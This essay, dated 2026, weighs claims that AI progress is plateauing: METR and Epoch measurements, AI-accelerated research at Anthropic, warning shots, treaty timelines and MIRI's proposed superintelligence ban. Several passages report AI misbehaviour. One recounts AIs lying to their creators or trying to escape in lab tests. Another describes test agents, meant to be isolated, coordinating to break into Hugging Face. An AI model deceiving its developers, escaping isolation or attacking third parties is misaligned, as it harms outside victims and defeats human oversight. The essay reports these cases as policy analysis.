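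A shortage of money now looks further away than when sceptics first raised the possibility. But private investors could still lose patience, and they can withdraw faster than a government can change its budget. Revenue also can't keep growing eightfold for many more years, because customers would run out of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI may still hit "some sort of wall" and that humanity may get a respite before superintelligence. This is consistent with their thesis, which includes no date for superintelligence. They agree with people who expect a plateau that a long pause could happen, but disagree about how likely it is.

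### The disappointment over GPT-5

By late 2024, people who argued that progress from scaling would level off had some support inside the industry. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes three news reports, published in quick succession, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing.

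OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD, but users quickly found elementary mistakes. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and opponents of AI regulation soon cited the disappointment too.

Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* gave the fullest version of the argument that month. He thought companies had turned to post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, when pre-training faltered. He compared this to tuning cars they had already built. In his view, it could make products somewhat better but could not produce the large leaps technology executives were promising. Marcus told him he wasn't hearing many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

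GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, however. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, so it couldn't show what a much larger training run would achieve. People were also comparing it with models that were only a few months old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, GPT-5 got 150, while GPT-4, from March 2023, got about 126. OpenAI had spread that improvement over several releases, so no single release looked like a large advance.

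### What the measurements showed next

Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167. The best score therefore rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's own version of the index shows almost the same rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

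METR's time horizon, which also grew, measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026, METR listed GPT-5's horizon as 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In May, it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", more than two doublings in about seven months.

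METR also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

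Several people have checked whether the trend depends on how METR analyses its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 16 hours might therefore be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37, but the horizons would still be growing rapidly.

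The statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress up to 2024 came from models moving through that easier range. GPT-5 was already well past it, so the growth since then is harder to dismiss.

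In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all such graphs. He argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. If he is right, a gain of 16 points a year can't establish that AI is improving steadily, let alone exponentially, or that it is "hitting the wall". Still, the lines kept rising, and they would have gone flat on almost any scale if new models had hardly been better than old ones.

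The sceptics had a stronger case about where the improvement came from. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares models trained to reason with models that weren't. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies hadn't concentrated on training models to work that way. So pre-training may well have been giving smaller returns in 2024, as Sutskever said, while other methods more than made up for it on the tasks that suited them.

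### Real work inside the AI companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do. He uses published figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI agents perform on research tasks from the companies' own employees. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment to the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. The task length estimated from benchmark scores would be 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

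Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who already knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's more important claim is that agents' performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. If so, waiting a couple of years won't close the gap.

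OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November 2026 gives mixed evidence on that. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is a large improvement in seven months, but agents still failed at more than half the tasks in both groups, whereas the best models on METR's benchmark succeed half the time at tasks of two working days.

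OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that OpenAI's figures may understate the improvement, because researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better. It also reports that OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

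METR has tried to make its own tests more like real research. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives results from an enlarged set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the added tasks would take a person far longer than the old ones, and others require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on the tasks where a computer can check success, some abilities were still growing exponentially.

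There is reasonable evidence that AI's usefulness is growing more slowly than its test scores, but not that it has stopped growing. Companies' willingness to pay for AI is further evidence against a plateau, though some may be paying for what they hope it will do later.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Limits on text and chips would matter less if AI could find ways around them. The best evidence so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute wasn't the cause.

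Nobody has yet shown that AI can double the pace of research and keep it there, though. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's speedup, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. The acceleration is also only a year old, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the early part of it.

The estimate also depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam thinks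 much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Their result is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

But leaving out Anthropic's unreleased models would miss some of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report, METR agreed that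 the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but without that evidence, everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

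Anthropic's employees thought that using the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company was progressing only twice as fast, which would be odd if they were right. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, and that may fully explain the gap. It is also possible that writing code and analysing results were never the main constraints on research, and that experiments still take as long as they did. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

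Whether a speed-up turns into runaway growth depends on a race between two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more work. Suppose that one improvement takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of improvements is then less than

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years

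In practice, some physical limit would stop the process, but by then AI might be far beyond human ability. If each improvement instead takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than five years. AI helps with the research in both cases, and it would be hard to tell them apart by measuring only the first one or two improvements.

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examined this in more detail in a 2026 paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a summary that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and one co-author say the most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power and capacity for experiments, and the possibility that an AI's skills might be too specific to one kind of algorithm. They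 don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The doubts about METR's figures mostly concern how large the acceleration was and what caused it. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean Anthropic is moving slightly faster than before, so none of these doubts supports the claim that progress has levelled off.

### The record of plateau predictions

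Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that making neural networks bigger wouldn't give them real understanding, and that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that. In April 2024, Marcus again said that LLMs were reaching diminishing returns.

In October 2026, Alexander wrote an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had been expressing similar doubts since GPT-2 in 2019. In a 2022 debate, one example of a task LLMs couldn't do was working out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023, Pinker noted that AI couldn't infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander thinks each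 generation should by default be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point".

The same ignorance should limit Alexander's confidence. If nobody knows where progress will level off, it could do so well above human ability or a little below it. Each model can be better than the last and performance can still approach a limit, just as the term A/N^α keeps shrinking toward zero as N grows.

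Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that scaling alone wouldn't produce AGI still stands, as does the similar view of most respondents in the AAAI survey. Opponents of this view now tend to forget that it was right. In 2022, many enthusiasts thought that larger models with more data might be enough. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from RL, longer reasoning and better tools, roughly as one would expect if scale alone were not enough. However, the further inference that progress would therefore slow down was wrong. Companies that found one method disappointing put their money into others, as MIRI had expected.

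This record is a reason to discount the next confident announcement of a plateau, much as Yudkowsky's failed forecasts are a reason to discount his dates. It is weaker evidence that no plateau will come. MIRI often cites the Wright brothers, but the later history of flight is more encouraging for sceptics. Aircraft became faster for half a century, and a prediction in 1930 or 1940 that speeds were about to level off would have been wrong. Yet airliners today fly no faster than in the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but it cost too much to run.

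If something similar happens to AI, it probably won't make superintelligence equally less likely in every period. Spending on AI can't keep multiplying for decades, so computing power may grow faster in the next few years than in any later period. Someone who accepts the argument about resources should therefore give less probability to superintelligence in the 2040s, but not necessarily much less to superintelligence by 2030. It could arrive while spending is still growing, or it could depend on a new idea, and nobody can predict when that would come.

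## Whether a long wait would make a ban pointless or premature

Sceptics who think superintelligence is decades away could oppose a ban as pointless, because there is nothing to ban yet, or as premature, because governments should write the rule later. They could also accept a ban, because nobody would lose anything they can currently build.

### The argument that there is nothing to ban

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist at the University of New Hampshire, has stated the belief behind the moot argument about as plainly as anyone. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote in a post that the news site Common Dreams quoted in late November 2026. She was warning about the people who control AI, and the quoted post did not mention a treaty, so the full argument is a reconstruction:

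1. Nobody will ever build a superintelligence.
2. A ban on something that nobody will ever build prevents nothing.
3. A ban on superintelligence is therefore pointless.

The argument that a ban would be pointless holds only if superintelligence would never arrive without one. If superintelligence is just far off, a ban that governments adopt now could still prevent it in 2060, as long as the ban lasts. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and their absence didn't make the treaty pointless.

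Some critics give reasons to doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive. Persuasion's essay against a treaty argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that runaway self-improvement is impossible because virtually all real processes eventually stop improving. Pinker, quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that ends in "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

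A superintelligence only has to be far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. An AI that still had to run experiments could meet that definition, so Pinker may be right about omniscience without ruling out superintelligence. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will surpass people in the same sense. Neither his argument nor Persuasion's shows whether improvement will stop below or above the human level.

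The argument that a ban would be moot also misdescribes MIRI's proposal, which would stop developers from making general-purpose models more capable. Companies are doing that now, so the ban would have something to prohibit whether or not their work leads to superintelligence. An opponent could still call the ban excessive.

### The argument that nobody would lose anything

It is hard to find anybody who defends the costless argument in full. A supporter of a ban might be tempted to use it on a sceptic: if you are right, signing costs you nothing, and if you are wrong, it saves your life. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

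1. Nobody will be able to build a superintelligence for several decades.
2. A ban takes away only superintelligence.
3. For several decades, therefore, nobody loses anything.

This argument applies only to a ban limited to superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers more. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence and would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had federal safety regulations. If superintelligence is forty years away, the prohibition would place almost no burden on companies for a long time, but the pause would affect them immediately.

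Enforcing a ban would also be a burden from the first day. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports an exchange between Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and wants a pause in training the most advanced models, and Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink. Hodak said a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That may exaggerate the monitoring that large data centres would need, but even modest monitoring would be some burden.

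People would give up little under a ban on only the finished superintelligence, but to enforce it a government would need to know when a developer was about to build one, and MIRI thinks nobody can tell. On MIRI's assumptions, an effective ban has to restrict things people already value, so it can't be defended on the grounds that they would give up nothing.

### The argument that the rule should come later

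Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, come closest to arguing that a ban would be premature. A review of their essay, published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, paraphrases them as saying that anything people do today to prepare for superintelligence "will turn out to have been mistargeted when the time comes". According to the review, they argue against safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They don't object to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

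Their essay came out in April 2025, before MIRI's book, so applying it to MIRI's ban takes some reconstruction:

1. Superintelligence is far off.
2. People will know more later and will write a better rule.
3. Governments will get a clear warning before anybody builds a superintelligence.
4. The warning will come early enough for them to negotiate a treaty and enforce it.
5. Governments should therefore wait.

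People who call a ban premature usually argue that superintelligence is far off and that governments could write better rules later. Their case depends just as much on governments getting warning before superintelligence arrives, because without it a government that waits for a better rule may never get to write it.

The worry about mistargeting is reasonable. A treaty drafted in 2016, after a program had beaten a Go champion, might well have focused on game-playing systems and overlooked language models. But a limit on computing power would have covered both, so how quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it regulates. MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection will apply to the treaty if the next important method needs few chips.

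Yudkowsky has an older answer to people who want to wait, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it right away. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky adds that anyone who proposed doing nothing yet would be procrastinating unless they had a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start.

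He was defending early research, and the aliens have a known arrival date, while superintelligence does not. But anyone who calls a ban premature should also be able to say what event would make it timely and how many years they expect to have left after that event.

### Whether the warning would be clear

MIRI says governments can't count on a clear warning. In "Will there be warning shots?", a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe". They don't expect the danger to grow in proportion to an AI's ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think AI might do nothing unmistakably alarming while it is too weak to be a threat, and that an AI strong enough to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first.

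A disaster that served as a warning would therefore almost have to come from a much less capable system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a deadly virus, AI companies could reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would respond to a clear warning. They recall that around 2010, some people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was mostly "a collective shrug". They compare this to COVID. Some experts think the pandemic may have started with a laboratory leak, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions.

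Experts never agreed that a laboratory was responsible for COVID, which weakens that example. The supplement also describes a success in aviation, where American regulators investigate every plane crash in great detail and have kept fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is different because nobody can find out exactly what went wrong inside a model. That is a good reason to doubt that developers could repair an AI after a warning, but a government could ban the AI without knowing why it failed.

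*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a mid-2026 analysis, lists eight conditions for a useful warning. The event has to be likely and come early enough for people to act. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want less AI development afterwards instead of more, and someone must have a policy ready.

By those standards, a pandemic created with AI could easily fail as a warning. Investigators might never trace it to AI, and the public would probably want AI to help make vaccines. Cyberattacks work better as warnings when people feel the effects. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little impression outside the security field. According to the analysis,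 there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response.

Any single event looks inadequate when judged against eight conditions, but governments don't need one event that meets them all. Several partial warnings could together be enough, a possibility the analysis leaves for future work. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about incidents, arguing that governments are often reactive by design and that pauses and mandatory oversight may become politically possible only after something has gone wrong. If so, the ban MIRI wants may depend on such a warning, even though MIRI tells people not to wait for one.

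People also have to agree that an event was a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so a sceptic can always call the event a minor bug that has since been fixed.

The sceptics' best reply is that progress so far has been gradual and visible. Collier expects each system to be fairly similar to the one before, which would give people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that inventing a method is only the first step. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes new AI capabilities from the products that companies build with them, and both from the later stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. He also stresses that the gap between models and products is big. If AI has to go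 through all those stages before it transforms society, the public will have warning.

That argument is persuasive for AI that has to find customers. It is less persuasive for the danger MIRI worries about most, an AI that speeds up research inside the company that built it, because such an AI needs no customers. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access. Even if progress is gradual, some of it will be visible to the public only when a company agrees to show it.

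### How long treaties take

Even a clear warning would be useless if it came too late to negotiate a treaty. Past agreements give some idea of how long negotiations might take, although the starting date of each effort is partly a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | Formal effort began | Text agreed | In force | Years from start to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1961 | 1968 | 1970 | 9 |
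| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 17 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 7 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1986 | 1995 | 1998 | 12 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles MIRI's plan because it relies on inspectors tracking physical materials. But it came into force 25 years after the first nuclear explosion, and it let five countries keep their bombs. Four more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty could still be worthwhile because each additional nuclear power made the world more dangerous without ending it. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so a superintelligence treaty with the same record would fail.

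The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for inspections, since chemical plants, like data centres, have many legitimate uses. An AI treaty might not take as long to negotiate, because the Cold War delayed the chemical weapons talks for years. But chemical weapons were easier to ban in other respects. Governments had already banned their use in 1925, and many generals thought they weren't very useful. AI companies and their governments, by contrast, expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

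The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example for people who want to wait. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. This visible sign helped, and governments signed the protocol two years later, before researchers had confirmed what caused the hole. But a few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. The first version also required countries only to halve their use of the main gases, and governments tightened it as they learned more. Tightening a treaty over time works when the damage builds up slowly, but governments might not get the chance to revise an AI treaty.

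Some agreements have been much faster. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that required countries to report nuclear accidents. Countries gave up very little by agreeing to this, and none had to close a reactor. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended above-ground nuclear tests by its members, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Diplomats had already been discussing a test ban for years, and the crisis gave them a reason to finish.

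MIRI's draft also begins with only two countries, the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union took less than three years, from 1969 to 1972, to negotiate a treaty limiting missile defences and bring it into force. A fast AI treaty is therefore possible, especially if diplomats draft it before they need it. But these examples make quick agreement look somewhat more likely than it is, because they leave out negotiations that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and no agreement followed.

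### Bans that came before the technology spread

In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol prohibiting lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet used such weapons widely, but a Chinese company was already advertising one for sale and the United States was developing others. The protocol is good evidence that governments will sometimes give up a weapon before it has harmed many people.

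The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers is weaker evidence that countries would ban something that might be decades away. Prototypes already existed, so nobody had to guess whether the lasers were possible or what they would do. Armies also gave up very little, since they could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance and had plenty of other weapons. The protocol has no inspection system, which is tolerable because a country that cheated would gain only a minor advantage. A superintelligence treaty would restrict a highly valuable industry and would need very good inspections.

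An older ban, on bombing from the air, came before the airplane. At the Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Several military powers, including France and Germany, refused to sign a new ban in 1907. In 1911, an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya.

This case supports both sides. Governments readily gave up aerial bombing when it hardly existed, which is an argument for banning superintelligence early. But they abandoned the promise just as easily once aircraft became useful, so an early ban without inspections or penalties might collapse when it was needed. The comparison fails in one respect, because nobody at the Hague thought a single aircraft could kill everyone.

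### Why the median date isn't enough

Sceptics often argue for waiting by citing a late median date, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence. But two people with the same median can disagree widely about how likely it is in the next ten years.

Suppose the median is 24 years away. In 2026 that means 2050, which happens to be the experts' median for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance *p* has to satisfy

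(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.5

which makes *p* about 2.8%. The chance that superintelligence arrives within *n* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*n*/24), or about 13% within five years and 25% within ten.

Another forecaster might be sure that nobody can build a superintelligence in the next ten years, and give it a constant chance of about 4.8% in each year after that. Her median would also be 24 years away, but her chance within ten years would be zero.

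The chance that superintelligence arrives before a treaty is in force also depends on how long the treaty takes. The next table gives that chance for different waits, assuming no warning makes governments hurry. The missile-defence treaty took roughly three years, and the larger agreements took closer to ten.

| Forecast and start of negotiations | Treaty takes 3 years | Treaty takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
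| Constant chance, start now | 8% | 25% |
| Constant chance, start in 5 years | 21% | 35% |
| No chance for 10 years, start now | 0% | 0% |
| No chance for 10 years, start in 5 years | 0% | 22% |

The forecaster who rules out superintelligence in the next ten years can safely wait five years to start negotiating a treaty if negotiations are quick. If negotiations take ten years, the same delay raises her risk from zero to 22%. She might therefore want negotiations to start now, though not necessarily the ban itself.

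A constant chance also means that superintelligence would never look close, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait until it does. A reader of Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, the forecaster who assumes a constant chance would still give a median of 24 years on the day before superintelligence arrived.

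Neither model is realistic, because real forecasters change their dates as they learn from events. But the example shows that reasons to expect a long wait on average don't justify delaying a ban unless they also make superintelligence very unlikely in the next several years. Erdil, for instance, has a fairly late median for full automation but still sees a real chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Forecasts for superintelligence also understate the urgency, because MIRI wants the halt in place before AI can automate AI research, which would probably happen before superintelligence.

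How much a government should worry about a 13% chance of superintelligence in the first five years depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. The risk of extinction in that period is about 1.3% if a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and about 12% if it would have a 90% chance. Someone who accepts the forecast could therefore still oppose an early ban if they think superintelligence is less dangerous than MIRI does. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would consider waiting safe only if the chance of early superintelligence were very small.

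### Whether 2026 brought the warning

Some events of 2026 look like the sort of warning that was expected to change people's minds. In July, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

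In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves. Altman said he agreed about pacing. But on 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over a coordinated slowdown.

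The calls became more urgent in November, after Alpöge said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams also quotes the statistician William Fithian, who noticed that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

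In an interview that covered the incidents, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Prospect's essay objects that Coxon's claims were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that people who promote AI and people who fear it both end up advertising its power.

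Prospect has a point about testimony, since a warning people have repeated for twelve years doesn't get much stronger when one more employee repeats it. But executives were now calling for their own industry to be more careful, which is at least somewhat surprising if they only wanted to sell AI. The objection also doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody could have reported in 2014.

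The attack is better evidence about how dangerous AI is than about how soon superintelligence will arrive. It showed that a leading developer had lost control of its agents, but breaking into a company doesn't require superintelligence, since human criminals do it too. Someone who doubts only that superintelligence is close can therefore consistently say that the attack was not the warning they were waiting for. Alpöge's announcement and METR's measurements at Anthropic are more relevant to timing. LeCun's "zero concerns" is about danger, so the attack challenges his view in a way that it doesn't challenge doubts about timing.

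Sceptics have named tasks they think AI still can't do, such as most of those in Marcus's bet with Brundage or, in LeCun's example, driving a car anywhere a person could. Such tests are useful for judging whether AI matches people, but AI might pass them only after a ban was needed. It could automate AI research before it could drive on every road, and a government that waited for the driving milestone would then have waited too long.

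As a warning, the attack met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, and AI was clearly to blame, but it caused no petrol queues and most people could ignore it. Protesters marched in London against AI extinction, and members of Congress called for a pause. By late November, the United States had a bill to ban superintelligence but had not enacted a ban. Yudkowsky's prediction that people would keep arguing about the warning signs has held up better than the supplement's suggestion that they would hardly react.

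Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people leave a building when an alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. To make warnings about AI more useful, the reader suggested that society pick a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and prepare to act when it happens. Governments could agree, for example, to halt development if outside inspectors found that AI had tripled the speed of AI research.

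The choice of advance would matter a lot. Yudkowsky observes that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, people learned mainly that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. A treaty that used chess as its trigger would have halted AI development in 1997. A trigger based on the speed of AI research is closer to what MIRI fears, but inspectors would need access that companies now grant voluntarily. Governments would also have to finish negotiating before the trigger was reached. If Hinton is right about having a year, there wouldn't be time to start negotiating afterwards.

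## What the ban would cost if superintelligence is far off

Even if superintelligence is decades away, MIRI's draft treaty would have serious drawbacks from the day it took effect, as Scher and colleagues admit. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 would expect the same drawbacks every year but a much later benefit.

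### What the draft treaty restricts

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs while it adjusts a model's parameters.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over code and data for review, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
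| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the cap, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, released in 2025, which is 460 times the cap. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for being cheap to train, used three times the cap.

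Under the cap, people could keep running the models they already have, and a developer could probably match the original GPT-4 with less than 10^24 FLOP, because training methods have improved since 2023. But no company could train anything close to today's best models. The limit on further training allows an existing model only a two-hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. This might hurt even more than the cap, since companies now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning.

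The limits on chips would reach beyond the large companies. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to declare their chips and keep them in a monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Scher and colleagues chose the number because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so secret training on a smaller cluster would be impractically slow. Inspectors would check how people used the chips in these facilities, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit how many the factories made each year.

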